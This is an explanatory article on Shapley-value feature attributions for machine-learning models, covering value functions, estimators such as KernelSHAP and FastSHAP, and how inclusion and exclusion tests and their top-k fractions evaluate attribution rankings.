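# Inclusion and exclusion tests of Shapley-value feature attributions

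## What is a Shapley-value attribution, and what would make one accurate?

A Shapley-value attribution is a list of scores that divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the parts of its input. The model might use a bank customer's record to estimate how likely the customer is to open a deposit account, or it might label photographs. Its prediction is the number it produces for one input, such as a probability of 0.9 for the label "dog". A feature is a part of the input that can be kept or removed, such as a column of a table, a patch of an image, or a word of a text. Each feature's score is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered the prediction. The explainer is the method or trained network that produces the scores.

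The rule for dividing the prediction among the features comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to share a group's earnings among its members when different combinations of members earn different amounts. Several researchers later applied the rule to models, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built it into SHAP, the tool that made it popular. Inclusion and exclusion tests check the scores by keeping or removing the highest-scoring features and measuring how the prediction changes. Interpreting these tests requires knowing what the scores are supposed to be, which the formula specifies less fully than it seems to.

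### The formula

Shapley's rule needs to know what the group would earn without some of its members. For a model, this information comes from a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are available. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark means factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The right-hand bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The left-hand bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are added in random order. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its average effect on the value function over all possible orders of adding the features.

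For example, suppose a model with two features outputs 0 with neither feature available, 0.2 with only the first, 0.4 with only the second and 0.9 with both. If the first feature becomes available first, it adds 0.2 and the second then adds 0.7. In the opposite order, the second adds 0.4 and the first then adds 0.5. The average contributions are 0.35 for the first feature and 0.55 for the second.

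These scores sum to 0.9, which equals v(all) − v(none). Shapley values always have this property, called efficiency, because the steps in any order lead from v(none) to v(all). Together the features produce 0.3 more than the sum of what each produces alone. This is an interaction, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each feature. The scores alone don't show this interaction, because a model without one, in which the first feature always adds 0.35 and the second always adds 0.55, would get the same attribution.

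Efficiency is one of four axioms that Shapley required of a fair division. The others are symmetry (interchangeable features get equal scores), the null-player axiom (a feature that never changes v gets zero) and linearity (if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores). Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four, which is the usual argument for preferring Shapley values to other attributions. However, the theorem takes the value function v as given, and a machine-learning model does not come with one.

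### Four ways to leave a feature out

Most models cannot run on an input with holes in it, so somebody has to decide what the output is when features are missing. The problem is not special to Shapley values: Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods that work by removing features and have to make the same decision. For Shapley values there are four main options, which Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe in detail:

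- With a fixed baseline, each missing feature takes its value from one chosen reference input, such as all zeros or the average of the data.
- A marginal average fills the gaps with values from many other rows of the data, regardless of what the available features are, and averages the model's outputs.
- A conditional average does the same, but only with values that are plausible given the available features.
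- A trained surrogate is a second model that learns to reproduce the original model's output from inputs with some features masked, and v(S) is its output for the set S.

The surrogate is a way of computing the conditional average. If its training reached the best possible solution, its output would equal that average, but in practice the output is an approximation.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model returns its first feature and ignores its second. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal in the data. For the input (1, 1), the model's output is 1, and the Shapley values are as follows:

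| Value function | v(none) | v(first) | v(second) | v(both) | Score of first | Score of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional average | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every row is exact. In the last one, the second feature gets half the credit although the model doesn't use it, because knowing the second feature is enough to know the first. The same happens with real data. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which did influence the model.

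Changing the baseline can change the scores just as much. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a model that multiplies its two features, with the input (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), each feature scores 0.5. Against (1, 0), the first feature scores 0 because its value matches the baseline, and the second scores 1. The way a feature is coded can also matter. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with sex as one of its inputs. Against an all-zeros baseline, a male person's score for that feature is 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the model and the person are the same.

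Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, concluded that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That goes a little far. The theorem still determines a single attribution once v is fixed, but it doesn't help anyone choose v.

The marginal average can show which of two correlated features the model computes with, which is useful for debugging, but calculating it requires running the model on combinations that never occur. A lecture by Covert and Lee (2022), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of a table row that is both "male" and "housewife", for which the model's behaviour is undefined. Covert and colleagues argue for the conditional average, as the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. However, it is hard to compute. Chen and colleagues point out that very few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet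 tall, so an average over the matching rows may include only one or two people. They recommend the marginal average for learning how the model's function works and the conditional average for learning what information its predictions depend on.

In practice, the software often determines which average people use. The SHAP package uses the marginal average by default, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), partly because the conditional average is so difficult to estimate. A paper that reports only "SHAP values" doesn't specify which quantity it computed.

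### Why exact values are rare, and how estimators get by

The formula uses v(S) for every possible set of features, and d features have 2^d sets. Twenty features have about a million sets, and computing v(S) for each may require an average over many rows of data. An image divided into a 14 × 14 grid of patches has 196 features and roughly 10^59 sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at around 20 features.

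Some models allow exact Shapley values to be computed quickly. For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. For decision trees and ensembles of trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the branching structure to compute exact values for certain value functions in a reasonable time. But Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that the problem is NP-hard for models in general, so no fast general method is known. Explainers therefore estimate Shapley values for neural networks.

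Permutation sampling is the most direct approach. It starts with no features, adds them one at a time in a random order, and records how much each one changes the output. It then repeats this with new orders and averages each feature's changes. One pass through 196 patches takes 197 evaluations of v. The estimates are right on average, and their variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders.

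KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, uses regression to fit one number per feature so that, for any set S, v(none) plus the numbers of the features in S is as close as possible to v(S). The fit minimises squared error, with the heaviest weights on very small and very large sets, and the numbers must sum to v(all) − v(none). With the right weights and all 2^d sets, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. In the two-feature example, the fit has to approximate 0.2 and 0.4 with two numbers that sum to 0.9. This sum is 0.3 too high, and the least-squares solution splits the excess evenly, which again gives 0.35 and 0.55. KernelSHAP saves time by fitting only a random sample of sets, but it has to start again for each input.

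DeepSHAP works only on neural networks. It runs the network on the input and on a baseline, compares the activity of each unit in the two runs, and passes the difference in output back through the layers to the features. Averaging over several baselines gives an estimate of the marginal Shapley values. This is fast because it never tries different sets of features. But the rules for passing the difference back are approximations, and Chen and colleagues class the result as biased. Adding baselines does not remove this bias, whereas more computing time does improve an estimate from permutation sampling.

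*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network in advance to return all of an input's scores at once. The network learns by minimising KernelSHAP's squared error across many inputs and many random sets, so it does not need exact Shapley values as training examples. The paper proves that a network with the lowest possible error would output exact Shapley values, provided its scores satisfy efficiency, but a real network does not reach that minimum. In experiments on Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes, training took about two and a half hours. The trained network then explained 1,000 images in under three seconds, while KernelSHAP needed 18 hours for the same images.

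Sampling methods have improved since then. One old technique is to evaluate each sampled set together with its complement, the features it leaves out. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved that this works because Shapley values depend only on the differences between v(S) and v of the complement. In the example above, the first feature's score is half of (0.9 − 0) + (0.2 − 0.4), or 0.35. Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the part of the value function that determines these differences. It had the best average rank in a comparison of eleven estimators on eight tasks.

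You cannot tell from an estimator's name which value function it is estimating. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on their images twice, once with a baseline of zeros and once with a surrogate. The two runs used different value functions, so even a perfect estimator would have returned different scores for each. When two explainers disagree, one of them may be estimating poorly, or they may be using different value functions.

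### Two meanings of "accurate"

The first meaning is estimation accuracy, which is how close an explainer's scores are to the exact Shapley values of a stated value function. The usual measure is the mean squared error between the two. This meaning is uncontroversial once the value function has been stated, and the only difficulty is obtaining the exact values.

The second meaning, faithfulness, is how well the attribution reflects what drives the model's prediction. There are no correct answers to compare with here, and researchers have measured faithfulness in ways that are not equivalent. According to Sarpong and Commey, some remove the top features and record how far the prediction falls, while others check whether the scores add up to the prediction. The second check is of little use for Shapley values, which always pass it because of the efficiency property. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*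 (2026) therefore calls the adding-up property "fidelity" and reserves "faithfulness" for whether an explanation preserves the causal influence of the features on the prediction. Under that definition, faithfulness depends on the choice of value function, even when the estimation is flawless.

For example, the conditional scores of 0.25 and 0.25 for the model that ignores its second feature have perfect estimation accuracy. They will mislead someone who wants to know which columns the model computes with, but not someone who wants to know which columns carry the information behind the prediction.

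Exact scores can also be poor predictors of the effect of removing a feature. In the first example, the second feature scores 0.55, but removing it lowers the output by 0.7, from 0.9 to 0.2. The Shapley value averages the feature's contribution over all orders, while the 0.7 drop is its contribution only in the order where it comes last.

Conversely, scores that are far from the Shapley values may do well in a test that uses only their order. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) points out that multiplying all the Shapley values by any positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged. Changing the scores unevenly can also preserve the ranking. For example, scores of 0.01 and 0.89 rank the two features in the same order as 0.35 and 0.55 and also satisfy efficiency, though they are badly wrong as estimates.

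Estimation accuracy is still the natural thing to check first, and researchers do check it for small tables. Jethani and colleagues used datasets with 12 to 96 features, ran KernelSHAP until its estimates stopped changing, and treated those estimates as the true values. They judged this computationally infeasible for images. The obstacle remains, and in the 2026 comparison by Fumagalli and colleagues, the vision model had only 16 features and the language model 14. Researchers have to judge an explainer for full-sized images or long texts without the exact values.

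Jethani and colleagues used inclusion and exclusion tests instead. These tests need only a ranking of the features and a model that can make predictions from part of the input, so they work for inputs of any size and any kind of attribution, including those not based on Shapley values. The tester must still choose what to put in place of a missing feature, and that choice also affects the test scores.

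## How do inclusion and exclusion tests work?

An inclusion test keeps the features that an explainer ranks highest and removes the others, while an exclusion test removes the highest-ranked features and keeps the rest. Both measure how much of the original prediction remains. If the ranking is good, keeping a few top features should be enough to preserve the prediction, and removing a few should be enough to destroy it. Sarpong and Commey consider it an advantage that these tests don't require anyone to label the important features by hand.

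### The procedure

Jethani and colleagues used the version below for FastSHAP. It requires a classifier, an explainer and a set of test inputs.

1. Run the original model on each complete input and record the class it predicts.
2. Get the explainer's scores for that class and rank the features from highest to lowest.
3. Choose a number k. For the inclusion test, keep the top k features and remove the rest. For the exclusion test, remove the top k and keep the rest.
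4. Predict the class again from the partial input and check whether it matches the class from step 1.
5. Calculate the share of inputs for which it matches. This is the agreement accuracy at k.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with k running from no features to all of them, and plot the agreement accuracy against the top-k fraction.
7. Take the area under each curve.

In step 4, some testers replace the missing features with other values and give the resulting input to the original model. Jethani and colleagues instead used an evaluation model, a surrogate that they trained separately for the tests.

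For the formulas, let cₙ be the original model's class for input n, let Tₙ(k) be the set of its k highest-ranked features, and let gₙ(S) be the class that the model in step 4 predicts when only the features in S are available. With N inputs and d features, the agreement accuracies at k are

Inc(k) = (1/N) × Σₙ 1{ gₙ(Tₙ(k)) = cₙ }

Exc(k) = (1/N) × Σₙ 1{ gₙ(all features except Tₙ(k)) = cₙ }

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. The trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, then gives the area:

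Inclusion AUC = (1/d) × Σ ( Inc(k − 1) + Inc(k) ) / 2, for k from 1 to d

The exclusion AUC has the same formula with Exc in place of Inc. A high inclusion AUC and a low exclusion AUC are good.

Some researchers add up or average the points instead of using trapezoids. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, showed that the plain sum and the trapezoid area differ by an amount that does not depend on the ranking. So the choice can't change which explainer scores better, but it can make scores from different papers incomparable.

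### A worked example with four features

Suppose a two-class model calculates a logit from four features,

logit = −1.5 + 3a + 1.2b − c + 0.5d

and predicts the positive class when the logit is above zero. In the input, all four features equal 1, and a removed feature becomes 0. The complete input has a logit of 2.2, so the model predicts the positive class. With every feature removed, the logit is −1.5 and the prediction is negative.

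The features don't interact in the logit, so the Shapley values of a, b, c and d are 3, 1.2, −1 and 0.5, which gives the ranking a, b, d, c. A second explainer might rank them b, a, d, c. The table shows the logit at each step. A positive logit means that the partial input gets the same class as the complete one.

| k | Keep top k (a, b, d, c) | Keep top k (b, a, d, c) | Remove top k (a, b, d, c) | Remove top k (b, a, d, c) |
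|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

For the first ranking, agreement in the inclusion test is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The four trapezoids have heights of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.875. This is the best possible score here, because the curve has to start at 0. For the second ranking, agreement is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which gives 0.625.

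The two rankings' results differ only at k = 1, because feature a alone is enough to restore the positive prediction and b alone is not. By k = 2 both rankings have selected the same two features, so the partial inputs are identical, and a test of only the top 50% would show a tie.

The inclusion test is less useful for some inputs. If a were 0 and the other features 1, the logit would be −0.8 and the model would predict the negative class, as it does when every feature is missing. The inclusion curve would therefore start at 1, before any features had been added.

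### What to measure

Agreement accuracy compares the new prediction with the model's own earlier prediction. Some tests use the true label instead. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022), for example, tracks a model's accuracy as more pixels are removed. The two measures differ on inputs that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, and an explainer correctly finds the patches responsible. Removing them may switch the prediction to "dog". Agreement then falls, which counts in the explainer's favour, but accuracy on the true label rises, which counts against it. Agreement is therefore the better choice for testing an explanation of what the model did. Papers don't always make this distinction clear, and Jethani and colleagues call their agreement measure "top-1 accuracy".

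Agreement is a coarse measure, however. With two classes, the probability of the predicted class can fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing agreement. Many researchers therefore plot that probability directly. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) does so on five image datasets for an explainer that gives Shapley values to shapes instead of patches. In the four-feature example, the ranking that starts with a has an inclusion AUC of 0.81 on the probability scale, and the ranking that starts with b has 0.72. Their exclusion AUCs are 0.26 and 0.37, respectively. The order is the same as before, but the gaps are smaller.

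Probability can also reveal differences that agreement misses. Feature c counts against the positive class, so removing it raises the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) reports the same effect for pixels that count against a class. Ranking the features by the absolute value of their scores gives a, b, c, d instead of a, b, d, c. The two rankings have the same agreement AUCs, but on the probability scale a, b, c, d is worse on both tests, at 0.79 for inclusion and 0.31 for exclusion. Ranking by absolute value is still common, and *MambaLIFT* (2026) uses it for pixels.

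A third option is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which for a two-class model is the logit itself. It spreads out probabilities close to 0 and 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds less than 0.01 to the probability but doubles the log-odds, from 4.6 to 9.2. An average over many inputs can therefore depend heavily on those where the model is most confident. In their lecture *Evaluating XAI*, Covert and Lee (2022) told students that the choice among these outputs should not make a big difference, but that the method of removing features can.

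When a model predicts a quantity, such as the price of a house, there is no predicted class to compare. Hama and colleagues instead plot the model's output and measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its two ends.

### The exclusion test is an inclusion test of the reversed ranking

When an exclusion test has removed the top k of d features, the bottom d − k remain. If someone turned the ranking upside down, those same features would be the top d − k. So for every k,

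Exc(k) for a ranking = Inc(d − k) for the reversed ranking

provided that both tests use the same replacement rule and the same model for partial inputs. One curve is the mirror image of the other, and mirror images have equal areas. The exclusion AUC of a ranking is therefore equal to the inclusion AUC of its reverse.

In the example, the reverse of a, b, d, c is c, d, b, a. Keeping c alone gives a logit of −2.5, keeping c and d gives −2.0, and adding b gives −0.8. The prediction returns only when a is added, at the end, so the inclusion AUC is 0.125, the same as the exclusion AUC of the original ranking.

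Many papers remove features in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. Removing the most relevant first is the exclusion test. Removing the least relevant first produces the same partial inputs as the inclusion test, in reverse order, because the top d − j features remain after j removals. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) treats removing the least relevant first as equivalent to insertion, which is another name for inclusion. An inclusion AUC and a least-relevant-first AUC are therefore the same result if they use the same replacement rule.

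An exclusion test removes the most relevant features first, which adds information to an inclusion test by producing new partial inputs. For d features, an inclusion test uses d + 1 sets of features, from the empty set to the full one. The exclusion test shares those two end points and adds d − 1 other sets. Together, the two tests cover 8 of the 16 possible sets for four features, and 392 of about 10^59 for 196 image patches.

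A test called "deletion" may remove either the most or the least important features first. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, define a deletion curve whose formula keeps the top d − i features after i steps. This removes the least important features first and repeats the insertion test, so the insertion AUC equals one minus the deletion AUC, as they note, if the masking is the same. They avoid an exact repeat by using blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. The second curve then tests the effect of another replacement rule, but it still doesn't show what happens when the most important features are missing.

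Several papers combine the two orders into a single score by subtracting the most-relevant-first area from the least-relevant-first area. *MambaLIFT* does this on 1,000 images, and *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* calls the same difference "symmetric relevance gain". By the identity, the score is the inclusion AUC of a ranking minus the inclusion AUC of its reverse. A random ranking scores zero on average, since it is on average no better than its reverse. In the example, the score is 0.75 for a, b, d, c and 0.25 for b, a, d, c. A reader can't tell from the combined score whether a ranking did well on both tests or on only one.

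### Why a ranking can pass one test and fail the other

Covert and Lee say that the ideal set of important features should be both sufficient and necessary. The features are sufficient if the model can make its prediction from them alone, which the inclusion test measures. They are necessary if the model can't make the prediction without them, which the exclusion test measures. A set can meet one condition but not the other when features carry overlapping information or work only in combination.

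Suppose a model has four features, p, q, r and s, but ignores r and s. In one version, either p or q is enough for a positive prediction, and in another, both are necessary. The table gives the AUCs for two rankings, again with agreement as the output.

| Model | Ranking | Inclusion AUC | Exclusion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| p or q is enough | p, q, r, s | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| p or q is enough | p, r, s, q | 0.875 | 0.875 |
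| Needs p and q | p, q, r, s | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Needs p and q | p, r, s, q | 0.125 | 0.125 |

When p and q are redundant, the ranking that puts p first and q last has the best possible inclusion AUC, because adding p restores the prediction immediately. It also has the worst possible exclusion AUC, because removing p does nothing as long as q is still there. When the model needs both features, the same ranking has the best possible exclusion AUC and the worst possible inclusion AUC. Someone who ran only one of the tests could miss that the ranking puts a relevant feature below two irrelevant ones.

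Images are redundant because neighbouring patches look alike. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) describes an explanation whose top patches are scattered across an object. The model can recognise the object from those patches alone, but also from the gaps between them, so the explanation does well on inclusion and badly on exclusion. An explanation that covers all of the important areas leaves nothing useful behind when they are removed. The paper concludes that disagreement between inclusion and exclusion is inherent in features that share information, not a defect in the measurements.

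Ancona and colleagues compared two attribution methods on an image of a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradients on the way from a baseline to the input, while the other method scores each pixel by removing it alone. They then removed pixels in the order each method ranked them, most important first. The output changed faster at first with the one-at-a-time ranking, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. Their explanation is that many pixels in the centre of the image matter little individually, because the others make up for any one of them, but removing several together lowers the output, which a method that removes one pixel at a time can't detect.

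*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply focused attribution maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. The paper argues for deletion because it starts from the real image, and so tests the model close to the input of interest, while insertion starts from a black image. This argument is fair for the early steps of each test, but over the full range both tests run between the same two images if they use the same replacement for removed pixels.

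For text, the usual counterparts of inclusion and exclusion tests are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that such measures can be unfair to some attribution methods, because the tester may erase more information when following one method's scores than another's. It corrects for the expected loss of information and uses the resulting curves to distinguish methods that find compact, sufficient evidence from those that find broad evidence.

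### Where the tests came from

The idea grew out of experiments on simple black-and-white images, in which researchers flipped the most relevant pixels and watched the model's score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They divided each image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the regions with random noise, most relevant first. After each step they recorded how far the model's score f had fallen, and then averaged over the steps:

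AOPC = average over images of (1/(L + 1)) × Σ ( f(original) − f(after k steps) ), for k from 0 to L

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is essentially an inverted exclusion AUC, so higher is better. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the most relevant part of the ranking. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and included a random ranking for comparison. On one dataset, a popular gradient-based method did worse than random. Their appendix also introduced the least-relevant-first order and the area between the two curves.

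Ancona and colleagues set one pixel at a time to zero, in both orders, and plotted the curves without calculating an area. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the names "insertion" and "deletion" in *RISE*. They ran both tests to the end and summarised each as an area under the curve (AUC). They objected to the standard practice of checking whether an explanation fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. A model may recognise a car partly by the road, and this check would then penalise a correct explanation.

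The deletion test in the RISE paper sets pixels to zero, and its insertion test restores pixels to a blurred copy of the image. Both tests measure the probability of the predicted class. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network, the paper's explainer, RISE, had an insertion AUC of 0.727 and a deletion AUC of 0.108. LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, was second on both, with 0.694 and 0.122. The reversal identity does not apply to these pairs of numbers because the two tests use different replacements for missing pixels.

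Jethani and colleagues introduced the terms "inclusion AUC" and "exclusion AUC" in the FastSHAP paper. They measured agreement instead of probability, and used an evaluation model instead of blurred or blank pixels.

### FastSHAP's results on images

Jethani and colleagues' experiment covered two image datasets, each with ten classes. Imagenette has 13,394 photographs, cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 smaller images, which they enlarged to the same size. The original models were ResNet-50 networks. For the tests, the researchers used 1,000 images and removed them patch by patch on a 14 × 14 grid. When a method scored individual pixels, they added up the scores within each patch.

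The comparison covered eight methods. Four estimate Shapley values: FastSHAP, DeepSHAP, KernelSHAP and KernelSHAP-S, which is KernelSHAP with the surrogate. Three use the network's gradients: Integrated Gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image; and GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the network's internal feature maps. The last, CXPlain, is a trained explainer that isn't designed to estimate Shapley values. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

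| Method | CIFAR-10 inclusion | CIFAR-10 exclusion | Imagenette inclusion | Imagenette exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.78 (0.77–0.79) | 0.42 (0.41–0.43) | 0.79 (0.78–0.80) | 0.51 (0.49–0.52) |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.86 (0.85–0.87) | 0.54 (0.52–0.55) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.61 (0.60–0.62) |
| KernelSHAP | 0.78 (0.77–0.79) | 0.64 (0.63–0.65) | 0.77 (0.75–0.78) | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) |
| DeepSHAP | 0.79 (0.78–0.80) | 0.65 (0.64–0.66) | 0.74 (0.73–0.75) | 0.69 (0.68–0.71) |
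| GradCAM | 0.76 (0.75–0.77) | 0.52 (0.51–0.53) | 0.74 (0.73–0.76) | 0.52 (0.50–0.53) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 (0.73–0.75) | 0.55 (0.54–0.56) | 0.73 (0.71–0.74) | 0.65 (0.64–0.67) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 (0.71–0.73) | 0.70 (0.69–0.71) | 0.73 (0.72–0.75) | 0.72 (0.71–0.73) |
| CXPlain | 0.71 (0.70–0.72) | 0.56 (0.55–0.57) | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.60 (0.58–0.61) |

FastSHAP had the best exclusion AUC on both datasets and KernelSHAP-S the best inclusion AUC. Jethani and colleagues concluded that FastSHAP was the most versatile method because it was the only one to excel at both tests. Their conclusion is reasonable, but some of the margins are small. On Imagenette exclusion, FastSHAP leads GradCAM by 0.01 and the intervals overlap. They also rank FastSHAP second only to KernelSHAP-S on inclusion. This is true for Imagenette, but on CIFAR-10 DeepSHAP beats FastSHAP by 0.79 to 0.78, and ordinary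 KernelSHAP ties with it.

SmoothGrad's two AUCs are nearly equal on both datasets, so by the reversal identity its rankings were hardly better than the same rankings reversed. A random ranking would also have equal AUCs on average. If those AUCs were close to SmoothGrad's, at around 0.7, then an inclusion AUC of 0.74 is much less impressive than it looks, and most of the methods differed more in exclusion than in inclusion. The comparison did not include a random ranking to confirm this.

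Jethani and colleagues repeated the tests with log-odds and found roughly the same order. The best method changed in one of the four columns. On Imagenette exclusion, GradCAM (7.77) moved ahead of FastSHAP (7.98), again with overlapping intervals. The log-odds inclusion and exclusion columns are probably on different scales, so it is safer to compare methods only within a column. Every method has a higher exclusion AUC than inclusion AUC, which on a common scale would mean that all eight rankings were worse than their own reverses, and the agreement results show no sign of that.

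Jethani and colleagues were surprised that KernelSHAP-S did well on inclusion, because its maps looked noisy. Redundancy may explain this, since scattered patches can be enough to identify an object, while removing them leaves much of it visible. But FastSHAP and KernelSHAP-S were both estimating Shapley values for a surrogate value function on the same grid of patches. If both had been exact, they would have produced the same rankings and the same AUCs. On CIFAR-10 their AUCs differed by 0.12 on exclusion and 0.08 on inclusion, in opposite directions, so at least one method had estimation errors large enough to change the ranking, though we can't tell which from the AUCs.

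## How is the top-k fraction chosen?

Testers choose the top-k fraction in four main ways. Some use one value, such as the top five features or the top 10%. Others use a short list of percentages, the whole range from 0 to 100%, or the smallest fraction whose removal changes the predicted class. All four summarise the same inclusion or exclusion curve but weight its parts differently, so the choice can change which explainer ranks first.

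### The four conventions

A single k suits explanations that people read as a short list. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) notes that explanations often show only a few features to avoid overwhelming the user. If the user sees five features, a test at k = 5 checks exactly those five. It doesn't check their order, because it keeps or removes them together, and it doesn't check the features ranked below them.

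Samek and colleagues averaged the results over their first 100 regions, so the order within those regions affected the average. Their results show that the stopping point can matter. On MIT Places, one of their three datasets, a gradient-based method clearly beat a random ranking "at least initially", so its advantage might not have held with a later cut-off.

Samek's average can fall as the test goes on. *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021) reports that it rose for the first 10 to 20 removals and then dipped, and explains that less important pixels are removed later and dilute the early differences. This explanation is incomplete because each step measures the total drop from the original prediction. The average can fall only if a later total drop is smaller than the average so far, which means the prediction has partly recovered.

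A short grid of fractions covers the whole range with little computation. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg and colleagues, 2019) benchmarks TreeSHAP at eleven fractions and takes the area under the resulting curve. Jethani and colleagues used the full range for FastSHAP. Hama and colleagues prefer to run the test until every feature has changed, so they don't need to choose a stopping point.

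The area under the full curve gives little weight to the short explanations that people read. On FastSHAP's grid of 196 patches, the first ten patches take up about 5% of the horizontal axis. If one explainer restores the predicted class with five patches and another needs ten, the first explanation is half as long, but its inclusion AUC is only 5/196, or about 0.026, higher.

The smallest fraction that flips the prediction looks like a different kind of measure, but it is closely related to the exclusion AUC. Suppose the predicted class changes when the k-th feature goes and never changes back. Agreement is then 1 before that step and 0 from there on, so the trapezoid rule gives

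Exclusion AUC = (k − ½) / d

If the prediction flips after k of d features are removed and stays flipped, the smallest flip is k/d, which is half a step more than the exclusion AUC. In the four-feature example, the two rankings flip the prediction after one and two removals, which gives exclusion AUCs of 0.125 and 0.375. If the class later changes back, the recovery raises the AUC but doesn't affect the smallest flip. An input that keeps its class even with every feature removed has no smallest flip, so testers need a rule for such cases.

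Hama and colleagues interpret a probability curve similarly. For a photograph of an albatross with a deletion AUC of 0.27, they say that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the bird at all. This interpretation is rough because the probability can decline gradually.

### What a percentage means for different inputs

The same percentage can cover very different numbers of features. The top 10% is about one column of a 12-column table, 20 patches on FastSHAP's grid, or 5,018 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. With 12 columns, a tester has to round 1.2 to a whole number, and each column takes up 8.3% of the axis. Choosing a fixed number of features avoids the rounding, but five words are a quarter of a 20-word sentence and only 1% of a 500-word article.

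The size of a feature also varies between experiments:

| Test | Feature | Share of the input per feature | Range of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | 9 × 9 pixels | 0.157% | First 100 features (15.7%) |
| Jethani and colleagues | 16 × 16 pixels | 0.51% | 0 to 100% |
| Møller and colleagues | One pixel | 0.002% | 0 to 100% |
| Lundberg and colleagues, kidney-disease data | One of 333 columns | 0.30% | Eleven fractions |

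Samek's 100 regions cover about the same area as 31 of FastSHAP's patches, but removing the same area may not change the model's prediction by the same amount. Removing a large patch can take away a whole eye, while removing the same number of scattered pixels may leave enough of the eye for the model to recognise. Large patches also hide mistakes, since an explainer gets full credit for a patch even if only one corner matters. Results for "the top 15%" are therefore hard to compare between papers unless they use the same features.

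### Signed or absolute scores

A feature's place in the ranking also depends on how the tester treats negative scores. In the four-feature example, feature c counts against the prediction, so it ranks last by signed score but third by absolute score. Ranking by signed score selects the features that support the prediction, while ranking by absolute score selects those with the largest effects in either direction.

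With a signed ranking, k can be too large for the question being asked. Once a test has included every feature with a positive score, it can add only features that count against the prediction, so an inclusion curve for the model's output may peak and then fall. In the same example, the logit peaks at 3.2 and drops to 2.2 when c is added to the other three features.

Lundberg and colleagues run separate tests to avoid mixing the two questions. Their "keep positive" test adds features from the most positive score down and measures how high the model's output goes. It never keeps a feature with a negative score, so even the last point on the curve can differ from the model's prediction for the complete input. The "keep negative" test starts with the most negative score and measures how low the output goes. In the matching removal tests, removing positive features should lower the output and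 removing negative features should raise it.

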